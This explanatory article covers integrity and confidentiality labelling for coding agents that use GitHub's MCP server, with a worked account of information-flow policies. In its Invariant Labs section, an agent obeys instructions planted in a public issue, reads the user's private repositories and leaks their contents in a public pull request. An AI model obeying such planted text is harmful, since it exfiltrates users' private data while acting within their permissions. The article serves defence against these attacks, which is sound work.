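# Labelling repository content by source and trust level in coding agents

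## How coding agents come to mix public and private repository content

Content labelling is a security technique for coding agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop with tools for reading and changing code, issues and files. Software gives each piece of text the agent reads an integrity label, which records how far the agent should trust the text, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Before the agent acts, other software checks the action against the labels of everything the agent has read so far. The technique comes from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. GitHub and its owner Microsoft built versions of it for coding agents in 2025 and 2026.

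A coding agent usually has the same access rights as the developer who runs it. The developer's GitHub account may have access to both a public project, where strangers post bug reports, and an employer's private code. An agent using that account can read both in one session and then write to either.

### The agent loop and its tools

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes the cycle inside the company's coding agent Codex, and the description fits most coding agents. The software around the model combines standing instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the software do something outside the conversation, such as run a command or fetch a file. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model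 again. The cycle ends when the model answers without making another tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Each query includes the earlier messages, tool calls and results, up to the limit of the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one query. An issue that the agent read at the start therefore stays in the prompt alongside a source file that it read much later. When the conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, combining text from many sources into one summary.

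The origin of the text is lost even earlier, when a tool result enters the prompt. In Bolin's example, the result is an item with three fields: its type, an identifier that links it to the tool call, and the text. The matching call contains the model's request, but neither item records who wrote the text or who else may read it.

Many of an agent's tools come from outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the custom connection that each new data source used to need. A program that offers tools over MCP is called a tool server. The agent's software requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and argument schema. The model then picks a tool and fills in the arguments. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026)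 release notes of 28 July, developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

That release also removed sessions from the protocol. Under the Model Context Protocol specification for tools, a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one tool call to the next. If it needs to link calls, it must issue an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. This matters for labelling because a request to publish something arrives with no record of what the agent read beforehand, and only the agent's side has the full history.

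GitHub runs its own tool server, the GitHub MCP server. Its June 2026 documentation advertises browsing and searching code across any repository the user can access (GitHub, 2026), and its default tools cover repositories, issues and pull requests. The server acts for the user through a sign-in or a personal access token, which takes the place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token carries its owner's access, minus any limits the owner sets. The older "classic" kind can open every repository its owner can. Its scopes limit which kinds of operation it permits, but not which repositories it can reach. An agent with a classic token and the scope for repository operations can therefore read both a public bug tracker and a private payroll system, if its user can.

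### Who can write what on GitHub

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository. A private repository is accessible only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organization owns it, certain members of that organization, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. Organizations under an enterprise account have a third visibility setting, "internal".

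A repository's visibility determines who can read it. By default, anyone with a GitHub account can also add text to a public repository, because doing so requires only read access. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most access: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The read role is enough to open an issue (a post that reports a bug or asks for a change), join a discussion, submit a review or send a pull request from a fork. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch, or parallel version of the code, into another. A fork is a copy of the repository that an outsider can edit before offering the changes back. Merging a pull request and pushing changes straight to the repository both require the write role, which developers often call push access.

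Administrators can now change that default. In February 2026, GitHub announced settings that let them turn off pull requests or allow only collaborators with write access to open them, though outsiders can still comment on those pull requests (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). GitHub announced the same choice for issues in June (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). A project that depends on bug reports from its users has a good reason to leave issues open.

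A public repository mixes text that warrants different levels of trust. Someone with write access either added the files on the main branch or agreed to merge them, but an agent can read an issue, a comment or an unmerged pull request before anyone has checked it.

Each comment on GitHub has an author association, a value that describes the writer's relation to the repository. GitHub defines the main values as follows.

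| Author association | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Owner | Owns the repository |
| Member | Belongs to the organization that owns the repository |
| Collaborator | Has an invitation to collaborate on the repository |
| Contributor | Has committed to the repository before |
| First-time contributor | Has not committed to this repository before |
| First-timer | Has not committed to anything on GitHub before |
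| None | Has no association with the repository |

Some of these values describe a person's history and are little help in determining their current rights. A contributor may have had a one-line correction merged years ago and never had push access.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Text from strangers can do harm mainly because models do not reliably treat it purely as material to work on. Simon Willison, an open-source developer, coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. In such an attack, text the agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the problem arises because the user's request, the developer's instructions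 and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas prompt injection harms the user, and the attacker may never have had direct access to the user's machine.

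The damage an injection can do depends on what data and tools the agent has. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing either the private data or the outward channel prevents the theft. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address can serve as the outward channel, because the address can contain the stolen text.

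Whether a session has the trifecta depends on all the tools available in it. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote that users routinely combine tools from several MCP servers, so nobody can judge whether a tool that searches email is safe without knowing which other tools the agent has. Willison had worried about people combining one server that read private data with another that took in hostile text. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's note on the attack described next, points out that GitHub's server supplies every part of the trifecta by itself.

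### The Invariant Labs demonstration

The standard case is *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published on 26 May 2025. The attack requires a user with a public and a private repository, and an agent connected to the user's account through the GitHub MCP server. For the demonstration, the researchers set up an account with a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details about the account's supposed owner. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Desktop application running Claude 4 Opus.

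The attacker, who had no special rights, opened an issue on the Pacman repository with instructions for any agent that might read it, then waited for one to do so.

The user made a harmless request for the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent fetched them through the tool server, which added the attacker's text to its context along with the rest. The model followed that text and made further tool calls to read the user's private repositories, whose contents entered the same context. It then wrote what it had found into a change to the Pacman project and opened a pull request there. Pull requests on a public repository are public, so the attacker could open the page and read the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

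No step broke an access rule, because the agent was acting as the account's owner, who may read issues on the public project, read the private repositories and open pull requests. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* similarly says that everything worked as designed. The fault lies in the sequence of requests, but GitHub checks permissions one request at a time.

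By default, Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have refused the first request for a private repository or the pull request at the end. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the software show the call's inputs first to prevent leaks. DevClass doubts that confirmation works in heavy use. It protects users only if they check every detail of the action, and after enough prompts few people will. In a 2026 post tagged "lethal-trifecta", Willison noted that Anthropic had since made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent Claude Code on most paid plans, which lets the agent take many actions without asking the user for approval.

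The demonstration shows that the path exists, but it gives no success rate, covers one model and one application, and uses an account that the researchers built for the purpose. DevClass calls the example contrived, and Invariant Labs sells products that address the problem. The company also claims that any agent using the server is vulnerable whatever its model, but it bases this claim on the architecture, not on tests of many models. A later model might well refuse the instructions in this particular issue. Willison responds that an attacker can rephrase an instruction without limit, and that a filter that stops 95% of attacks gets a failing grade in web security. GitLost, another attack on agents that work with GitHub, followed in July 2026.

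### Why a server patch falls short, and what separation costs

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone by patching its server. The tools are not malicious, and the server's code has no bug to fix. The harm arises when an agent carries text from one correct response into another correct request, so the fix has to be in the system that runs the agent. This differs from tool poisoning, an earlier class of attack in which the tools themselves were malicious and removing them removed the danger.

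GitHub has nevertheless added substantial protections on the server since then. In December 2025, it began stripping invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025). This removes text hidden from human readers, but the instructions in the Invariant Labs issue were visible. The same release added an optional "lockdown mode" for public repositories. In this mode, the server returns an error when an agent requests an issue or pull request whose author lacks push access, and it filters out comments by people without that access. An agent in lockdown mode that requested the attacker's issue would have received an error instead of the text.

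A server can therefore break the trifecta by filtering out content from outsiders, so GitHub could do something useful. But the filter would hide honest outsiders' content as well as the attacker's. DevClass called a filter of this kind crude for that reason when a user proposed one in 2025. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports, for example, would see few of them.

Blocking the outward channel has a similar drawback. The GitHub MCP server has a read-only mode, which the protocol's maintainers say about 17% of its users turn on. This mode would have prevented the pull request in the demonstration, but it also prevents every pull request the user wants.

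GitHub recommends its newer "fine-grained" tokens, which the owner can limit to chosen repositories belonging to a single user or organization. A token limited to the Pacman game would have kept the private data out of the attacker's reach. However, these tokens still give read access to every public repository on GitHub, so the agent can still encounter hostile text, and a developer whose task spans a public and a private repository has to include both, which makes the same attack possible again. Fine-grained tokens also have gaps that push people towards classic tokens. Developers cannot use them to contribute to public projects of which they are not members, which is how a great deal of open-source work happens, and one token cannot cover two organizations.

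Milanta and Beurer-Kellner find token permissions too rigid and propose that software enforce a limit of one repository per session while the agent runs. Their example policy raises a violation when two tool calls are both repository actions but differ in the repository's name or owner. In the demonstration, the policy would have allowed the request for the Pacman issues. It would have stopped the first request for a private repository, because that request named a different repository, and no private text would have reached the model.

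The rule is simple to state and check, and applying it does not require interpreting any text. Invariant Labs describes it as keeping full functionality within authorized boundaries, which is true only of work that fits inside one repository. If a developer is repairing a public library because a private application that depends on it has broken, the agent would need to see both. Under the rule, the developer must split the job into two sessions and copy the findings across by hand. The rule also blocks combinations that could leak nothing, such as two public repositories or two private ones with exactly the same readers, because it compares repository names and ignores their visibility.

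A policy that permits only one repository per session also fails to stop some attacks. An attacker can still file an issue that leads the agent to make a bad change in the permitted repository. In a session on a private repository, the agent may still read hostile text on a web page or in a log, and it could then send the private code out through a tool that isn't on the policy's list of repository actions.

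Labels would let the software decide whether to intervene based on who wrote the text the agent has read, who is allowed to see that text and who will see the result. The agent could then work freely across repositories unless a stranger's text might be influencing an action or private content was about to reach people with no right to read it.

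## What the two labels mean and how they combine

In the simplest scheme, an integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label is either public or private. Each pair of values has an order, which lets software compare labels and combine them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this order in FIDES, an experimental agent built at Microsoft:

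- trusted ⊑ untrusted
- public ⊑ private

The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to". Public text may go into a private file, but not the reverse. Trusted text may go anywhere, while untrusted text may not go where the system requires trusted text. The higher label is the more restricted one, so "untrusted" is at the top of its scale.

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at or above both. Trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted, and public ⊔ private is private. When an agent summarizes a maintainer's note together with a stranger's comment, the summary is untrusted.

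Software tracks both scales at once, so there are four possible labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Release notes on a public project |
| Untrusted, public | A stranger's issue on a public project |
| Trusted, private | A source file in a private repository |
| Untrusted, private | A private repository's build log, which may include text from downloaded packages |

Joining anything with trusted, public text leaves the other label unchanged. Joining anything with untrusted, private text gives untrusted, private. Joining trusted, private text with untrusted, public text also gives untrusted, private, and this is the only pair whose result differs from both inputs. It occurred in the Invariant Labs demonstration, where the attacker's issue was untrusted and public, and the owner's files were trusted and private. Once the agent had read both, its context was untrusted and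 private.

These ideas predate language models. In 1973, Bell and LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation set out rules for protecting military secrets that barred a program from reading above its clearance or writing below it. In 1977, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, so that a program could not read less trustworthy data or write to more trustworthy places. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning showed that many such systems share one mathematical structure, the lattice, in which any two labels have a join.

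Denning also explained why combined data must take the stricter value. Suppose a program may not copy a private number into a public file but may write the sum of that number and a public number to the file. The program could set the public number to zero, and the sum would then be a copy of the private one. The result therefore needs a label at least as strict as each input's. It doesn't need a stricter label than that, because a program could send the inputs separately to any place allowed to receive both and combine them there.

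Software usually cannot tell which parts of a language model's prompt shaped its answer, so by default the answer gets the join of the labels on everything the model read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conservative over-approximation. A reply that reveals nothing private still gets a private label if the prompt included a private file.

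### Reader sets

The word "private" hides the fact that different private repositories have different readers. A reader set is a confidentiality label that lists them. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both:

{A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {A,B,C} ∩ {B,C,D} = {B,C}

A isn't allowed to read the second file, and D isn't allowed to read the first. Joining two labels means intersecting their reader sets, so a smaller set is a stricter label. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that public text is labelled with the set of all users. Combining public text with other text therefore leaves the other text's label unchanged.

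Checking reader sets can prevent a leak that a check on two-valued labels would miss. If the agent writes a summary of both files into the first repository, the two-valued check would allow it because the summary and its destination are both private. A could then read material from the second file. A check on reader sets would block the write because the reader set {B,C} excludes A.

Costa and colleagues also describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union. If A, B and C could have written one file and B, C and D the other, any of the four could have contributed to the combination.

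### Why some documentation says "meet"

The GitHub MCP server attaches labels to some of its results, and its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go packages, calls the combining operation a "meet". A meet is the opposite of a join. It is the highest label at or below both labels being combined. The documentation still describes the result above, in which one private repository makes a whole set of search results private, because it puts the widest readership at the top of the order instead of the bottom.

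The numbering of military levels shows the same effect. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) numbers the levels upwards from unclassified, so the join of two levels, which is the more secret one, has the larger number. *Examples of Lattices*, from *Cryptologic Quarterly*, numbers them downwards from the most secret, so the join is still the more secret level but has the smaller number.

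Mixing the conventions can cause errors. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), a pull request to the GitHub MCP server, added labels to issue searches covering several repositories. In the first draft, a search that matched one public and one private repository got the label "public", so text from private issues would have carried a public label. The author justified this as the join, and a test in the draft expected "public wins". A reviewer pointed out that a reader of the combined result must have access to every private repository in it, and the author changed the rule before merging the code.

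The search tool gives the whole list of results one label. According to the package documentation, once items are in the agent's context together, the agent can copy them together to any destination. Separate labels would help only if the software could send each item to a different destination.

The meet is useful when data has several destinations. If an agent posts the same text in two places, the software needs to check the text against everyone who can see either place. That group is the union of the two sets of readers, which is their meet in the order used here.

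### Labels as sets of tags

Someone has to decide what counts as private or trusted. In the 1990s, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov developed a decentralized model in which each owner of data sets the restrictions on that data. Myers wrote *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (1999) amid growing concern about the privacy of data handled by downloaded programs.

Krohn and Tromer's *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* describes Flume, an extension of Linux that uses a decentralized model. A label in Flume is a set of tags, which are tokens with no built-in meaning. A confidentiality tag marks a kind of private data, and an integrity tag means that someone has vouched for the data. Data becomes more restricted as it gains confidentiality tags and less restricted as it gains integrity tags. When two pieces of data are combined, the result therefore has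 every confidentiality tag from either piece, but only the integrity tags that both pieces have.

The program that creates a tag controls it and can let every other program add the tag to its own label, and so read the data, while keeping the right to remove the tag. Other programs can then work with the data but cannot publish it. In a centralized system, only a security officer has these powers.

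Two of the powers, declassification and endorsement, matter throughout this subject. Declassification is a deliberate decision to release data to more people, by removing a confidentiality tag or enlarging the set of permitted readers. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to trust data more, by adding an integrity tag or changing the data's label from "untrusted" to "trusted".

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an untrusted email, where each item requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten, but otherwise the user must approve each one separately. Their agent, Prudentia, offers endorsement but not declassification, because whether private data may be released usually depends on the particular message and recipient.

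GitHub uses tags in Agentic Workflows, its system for running coding agents on routine repository jobs. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives two rules:

- **Read rule.** The content's confidentiality tags must be a subset of the agent's, and its integrity tags must include all those in the agent's required minimum.
- **Write rule.** The destination's confidentiality tags must include all of the agent's, and its integrity tags must be a subset of the agent's.

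We can test the rules on a private repository called payroll and the public Pacman project. Files in payroll have the confidentiality tag "payroll" and the integrity tag "approved". Pacman has no confidentiality tags. Its main branch has the integrity tag "approved", but a stranger's issue has no tags. One agent has the tags "payroll" and "approved", and a second agent has no tags.

| Action | Agent with "payroll" and "approved" | Agent with no tags |
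|---|---|---|
| Read a payroll file | Allowed | Blocked: the agent lacks "payroll" |
| Change a payroll file | Allowed | Blocked: the agent lacks "approved" |
| Read a stranger's Pacman issue | Blocked: the issue lacks "approved" | Allowed |
| Comment on that issue | Blocked: the issue lacks "payroll" | Allowed |
| Change Pacman's main branch | Blocked: the branch lacks "payroll" | Blocked: the agent lacks "approved" |

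Neither agent could carry out the Invariant Labs attack, because the one that can read the private files never reads the issue. An agent with only the "approved" tag could maintain Pacman's code, but it could not read strangers' issues or payroll files.

A small program called a reference monitor makes these comparisons without interpreting the tags. A separate program, the guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags. Developers can add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard, without changing the monitor. So far, Agentic Workflows uses the system only to withhold untrusted content. It tracks confidentiality tags but does not enforce them, so the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories, as GitHub acknowledges.

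### Three policies for actions

A policy sets which labels an action may have. The software checks the label of the context in which the model chose the action, and can also check the label of each argument, such as the recipient or the text of a message. An agent can make a trusted decision to send untrusted text, for instance by forwarding a web page that its main model has not read.

The *integrity policy* allows an action only if the model chose it in a trusted context and every argument that matters is trusted. The *confidentiality policy* allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. *Robust declassification* allows the agent to send data if either policy allows it, so private data can reach readers outside its reader set only when no untrusted text could have caused the release.

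The policies give different results when an agent publishes text that carries the same label as its context:

| Context label | Integrity policy | Confidentiality policy | Robust declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted, private | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted, public | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted, private | Block | Block | Block |

Robust declassification blocks only the last row, which is Willison's lethal trifecta. A developer can still tell an agent to move a function from a private application into a public library if the agent has read nothing untrusted. An agent that has read only public material can still answer a stranger's issue.

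Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. An attacker could still make the agent delete a branch or send a misleading message to someone entitled to read it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore apply the integrity policy to consequential actions, robust declassification to tools that send data out, and no restriction to harmless calls. Opening a pull request fits the first two categories because it proposes a code change and publishes text. If a project treats it as consequential, an agent that has read a stranger's bug report needs someone's approval before it can propose a fix.

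Robust declassification also assumes that a release in a trusted context is intentional. But models make mistakes even without an attacker, so this policy would let an agent publish a private file by accident. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can trigger any action that a user's request can. Requiring both the integrity and the confidentiality policy would prevent the accident, but it would also stop the developer from publishing the function intentionally.

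### A fixed floor or a changing label

Software can apply integrity labels when the agent reads or when it acts. With an integrity floor, the software withholds everything below a set level. GitHub's filter works this way, with five trust levels instead of two. The agent's own label never changes, so nothing it reads can reduce what it may do later. The drawback of a high floor, as with lockdown mode, is that the agent doesn't see honest strangers' bug reports.

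The alternative is to let the agent read everything and update its context label, which is the join of the labels on all it has read so far. The agent starts out trusted and public. After it reads a stranger's issue, the context becomes untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks consequential actions from then on. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use a rule of this kind, a "low watermark" policy, for which they cite Biba. To keep one careless read from restricting the rest of a session, they let a separate sub-task read untrusted text under its own label and return a sealed result, which leaves the main agent's label unchanged.

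A changing label can itself leak information. Krohn and Tromer give an example in which an attacker controls two programs, a sender and a receiver. The sender has read a two-bit secret, 01, and the receiver has an empty label. The receiver starts two helpers, one for each bit, also with empty labels. The sender messages the first helper because the first bit is 0, and sends nothing to the second because its bit is 1. The message raises the first helper's label. That helper then sends nothing to the receiver, because doing so would raise the receiver's label too. The second helper waits, receives no message and sends the receiver a 1. The receiver assumes 0 for the missing bit and now has the whole secret, with its label still empty.

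Krohn and Tromer calculate that this method could leak kilobits per second on Asbestos, an operating system whose labels change automatically. Flume prevents this leak by requiring a program to change its label before it receives the message. A helper can then receive from the sender or write to the receiver, but not both.

FIDES allows leaks of this general kind. It controls the direct copying of private data, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may learn a little about that data from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee as impractical because it would rule out nearly every public write after a private read.

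### What a guarantee depends on

The guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are right. GitHub gives the example of an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account. The software would still label the attacker's comments as approved, so a correctly working check would let them through.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with built-in prompt injections. Against a basic agent without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, no attack broke the policies on either FIDES or the basic agent. The researchers had labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it does not measure how often a real system would label content correctly.

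The software must also check every route that data can take. Denning considered finding all of these routes the main difficulty, and noted that ADEPT-50, an earlier system that tracked what each program had opened, apparently let a program with top-secret clearance write to an existing unclassified file, regardless of what it had read. Coding agents have a similar gap in the shell, where they run commands on the user's computer. Kim and colleagues point out that a command can read a file without showing its contents to the model, so the agent's context label does not reflect that the file was read.

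## Labels based on repository visibility and type of content

The GitHub MCP server labels the content a tool returns by its type and by whether it is public or private, which usually depends on the repository. The server doesn't examine the text or look up the author, so a maintainer's issue and a stranger's issue on the same project get the same label.

The server adds labels only if the user turns on a feature called `ifc_labels`. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* announced the feature and describes it as joint work with GitHub. Version 1.0.4 of the labelling package, which pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) dates to 11 May 2026, had a rule only for the user's own profile. A week later, version 1.0.5 added rules for files, issues and searches. Version 1.3.0 added thirteen more rules.

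A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs for a project, such as a set of tests, and an artifact is a file that the job produces. An advisory describes a security flaw in software. A gist is a snippet of text or code that a user shares outside any repository. The main rules follow, with the reasons given in pkg.go.dev's *ifc*.

| Content | Integrity | Confidentiality | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
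| Files, commits and diffs | Untrusted in a public repository, trusted in a private one | Follows the repository | Outsiders can get content into a public repository through a pull request, but only collaborators can push to a private one |
| Issues | Untrusted | Follows the repository | An attacker can control the text |
| Releases | Trusted | Follows the repository, but private if the result includes a draft | Only people with push access can publish releases or see drafts |
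| Names of branches, version tags and issue labels such as "bug" | Trusted | Follows the repository | Creating them requires push access |
| Workflow definitions, logs and artifacts | Untrusted | Follows the repository | Logs repeat text from pull requests and downloaded packages, and outsiders can propose changes to a public project's workflows |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private | Alerts quote suspect code, exposed secrets or advisories, and only people with a security role can read them |
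| Advisories in GitHub's public database | Untrusted | Public | Outside authors write them, and anyone can read them |
| A repository's own advisories | Untrusted | Public only if the repository is public and every advisory in the result is published | Outside authors write them, and only maintainers can see unpublished ones |
| Gists | Untrusted | Follows the gist's own setting | Users can write anything in a gist, and only people with the address can read a secret one |
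| Notifications | Untrusted | Private | They point to text by other users and may concern private repositories |
| Lists of collaborators and team members | Trusted | Private | GitHub maintains the lists and restricts who can see them |
| The user's own profile | Trusted | Private | GitHub maintains the data, which includes details that only the user can see |

### Why committed files can be untrusted

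The stated reason for the rule on files is that outsiders can land content in a public project through pull requests. Since someone with write access must approve any change to the main branch, this reason holds only if a maintainer's decision to merge isn't enough to make the text trustworthy to an agent. That view is reasonable, because a maintainer who reviews a patch is mostly checking whether the code works and may overlook instructions to an agent in a comment or a test file.

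In a private repository, an attacker would need a collaborator's account or cooperation to push text directly. The rule therefore labels the files as trusted, although a collaborator can still copy in text from outside.

Publishing a release and merging a pull request both require push access, but the server treats releases more leniently and labels release notes trusted even in a public repository. This is probably because maintainers usually write their own release notes but often merge other people's code. However, GitHub can generate release notes from the titles of merged pull requests, so notes labelled trusted can include an outsider's words.

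The strict rule for files makes open-source work harder. As soon as an agent opens a file in a public project, its context becomes untrusted. Under the integrity policy, it then needs approval for every consequential action, even if a maintainer is using it to work on code that the maintainer wrote. Robust declassification is less of a burden because it lets an agent publish public text regardless of the integrity label. But in a public project, source files, strangers' issues and build logs all get the same untrusted label, so the agent can't use the label to tell them apart.

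The same text can also get different labels depending on which tool returns it. In a private repository, a workflow definition is trusted if the agent reads it as a file but untrusted if the agent requests it through the workflow tools. The names of issue labels (GitHub's term for markers such as "bug") raise a similar problem. *Add ifc label for issue_read tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) treats everything the issue-reading tool returns as untrusted, including an issue's labels, because users write the label descriptions. *enhance update_issue_labels tool with method options* (MayorFaj, 2026) proposed returning an issue's labels as trusted data under the existing rule for repository data, because only collaborators can define them. That proposal came four days after GitHub released version 1.4.0 of the server on 17 June.

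### Issues in private repositories

According to Microsoft's announcement, files and issues from private repositories are labelled "trusted, private". The published code instead labels every issue untrusted, and gokhanarkan included a test to check that comments on a private repository's issue get this label.

The difference affects what an agent may do. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described in an issue on a private payroll repository. The integrity policy lets the agent change the code without approval only if the issue is trusted. If the agent later tries to publish part of the payroll code, robust declassification would likewise allow it only if the issue is trusted.

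Microsoft's version makes some sense, because a stranger cannot open an issue in a private repository. But a contractor with read-only access could still open one, and employees may paste customer emails or error reports into issues. The stricter label is therefore safer. The package documentation is also the better guide to what the server does, because it describes the code that assigns the labels.

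Microsoft's claim that an agent can work within private repositories without interruption is still partly true after this correction. Under robust declassification, an agent that has read only one private repository can write back to it, even after reading an untrusted issue, because the same people can read the data before and after the write. However, the integrity policy would still require approval for a consequential change.

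### Private data from public repositories

A public repository can hold data that the public cannot see. For example, a draft release is visible only to people with push access. An unpublished advisory may describe a flaw that attackers could exploit before the maintainers fix it. Alerts from secret scanning, which looks for passwords and keys in code, contain the secret itself.

If confidentiality depended only on the repository's visibility, drafts, unpublished advisories and security alerts in a public repository would all be labelled "public". An agent could then read an unpublished advisory on the Pacman project and repeat its contents in a public issue, and the confidentiality policy would allow it. The rules therefore make drafts and unpublished advisories private, along with all security alerts. A list of releases is private if it contains even one draft.

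Lists of collaborators are private for a similar reason. According to pkg.go.dev, only people with push access can list a repository's collaborators, even if the repository is public. The list can still be trusted because GitHub maintains it and outsiders cannot edit it.

The rule for the user's own profile is correct but can restrict an agent a great deal. The profile tool's whole result is private because it includes three counts that other people cannot see: the user's private gists, the private repositories the user owns, and the total number of private repositories. GitHub strongly recommends the group of tools that includes the profile tool, so an agent may well call it early to find out whose account it is using.

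Suppose an agent fetches the profile, reads a stranger's issue on the Pacman project and tries to post a reply. Its context is now untrusted and private, so robust declassification blocks the reply, even though the only private information in the context is the profile's three counts. The server could avoid this by offering a version of the profile without the counts and labelling it public.

### A search across several repositories

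One search can return issues from several repositories, so the server has to combine their labels. An example with three repositories shows what was wrong with the "public wins" rule that a reviewer had reversed:

- Pacman is public.
- Payroll is private, and its readers are Ana, Ben and Chloe.
- Billing is private, and its readers are Ben, Chloe and Dev.

Ben asks an agent to find issues that mention a timeout. In the first draft by gokhanarkan, one public match made the whole result public. Without one, the result's readers were the people who could read every matching repository. The merged version ignores public matches and intersects the reader sets of the private ones. Every issue is untrusted, so the two rules differ only in the readers they allow:

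| Repositories with a match | Readers under the first draft | Readers under the merged rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman only | Everyone | Everyone |
| Pacman and payroll | Everyone | Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| Payroll and billing | Ben and Chloe | Ben and Chloe |
| Pacman, payroll and billing | Everyone | Ben and Chloe |

The last two rows show the error most clearly. The results of a search that matches issues in payroll and billing can go only to Ben and Chloe. Under the first draft, adding one match from Pacman would open all the results to everyone, including the payroll and billing issues.

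An attacker could have exploited the first rule by opening a Pacman issue containing words that developers often search for. Whenever a search returned that issue alongside private ones, the server would have labelled the private issues public too.

Searches for repositories now follow the same rule as searches for issues. An early plan, recorded in gokhanarkan's pull request for the issue-reading tool, was to label every repository search public because the user already had access to each repository found. That plan had changed by the time the pull request was merged. A user's access to a repository doesn't make the search result safe to publish. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the leaked information included the name of a private project.

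A search with no matches gets the label "untrusted, public", since it returns no data from any repository. A reviewer suggested omitting the label in this case but did not insist. An empty result can still reveal information about private repositories. Suppose a stranger's issue leads an agent to search private repositories for a company's name and then post a comment. If the search finds nothing, the context stays public and the agent can post. If it finds a private issue, robust declassification blocks the comment. The attacker can therefore learn whether the name appears by checking for the comment. This small leak resembles the one Krohn and Tromer described for labels that change automatically.

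### One label for the whole result

The server gives the whole result one label instead of labelling the Pacman issue public and the payroll issue private. Both issues enter the agent's context together, and pkg.go.dev warns that separate labels would encourage unsafe declassification. A "public" label on the Pacman issue might suggest that a comment was safe to post even if the model had also drawn on the payroll issue. Likewise, one secret gist makes a whole list of gists private.

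The drawback is that a single item can restrict many others. If a search finds 29 public issues and one private issue, the whole result is private. Running a narrower search afterwards doesn't help, because the agent's context already includes the private issue. The developer has to start a new session and search only the public repositories.

Labels on individual items would be useful if the software could keep some items away from the main model, an approach Microsoft wants to develop. The agent could see the public issues directly, while the software held the private ones in variables that only a separate model without tools would read. The private issues would then not directly influence the comment, so the comment could remain public.

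### Failed lookups and missing labels

To label a file, the server must make an extra request to GitHub to check whether the repository is private. In the early code for files, if that request failed, the server labelled the content public and untrusted, which could have marked a private file as public. The version described in *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) returns the file without a label instead. The agent can continue its task, and the server can retry the lookup later. At that stage, the pull request described the label as "best-effort metadata", which was not yet meant to control access.

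Leaving out the label avoids a false statement, but the agent's software then determines how the content is treated. If that software treats unlabelled content as public and trusted, a failed lookup removes all protection. The safe choice is to treat unlabelled content as untrusted and private until more information is available. The server could also assign the untrusted and private label itself, but this would block some harmless actions whenever a lookup failed.

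This problem particularly affects searches because one failed lookup removes the label from the whole result. If a search covers 30 repositories and each visibility lookup has a one in a thousand chance of failing, about 3% of such searches will have no label. Searches that cover many repositories are also the most likely to mix public and private content. Searches for repositories don't need the extra lookups because GitHub's response already shows whether each repository is private.

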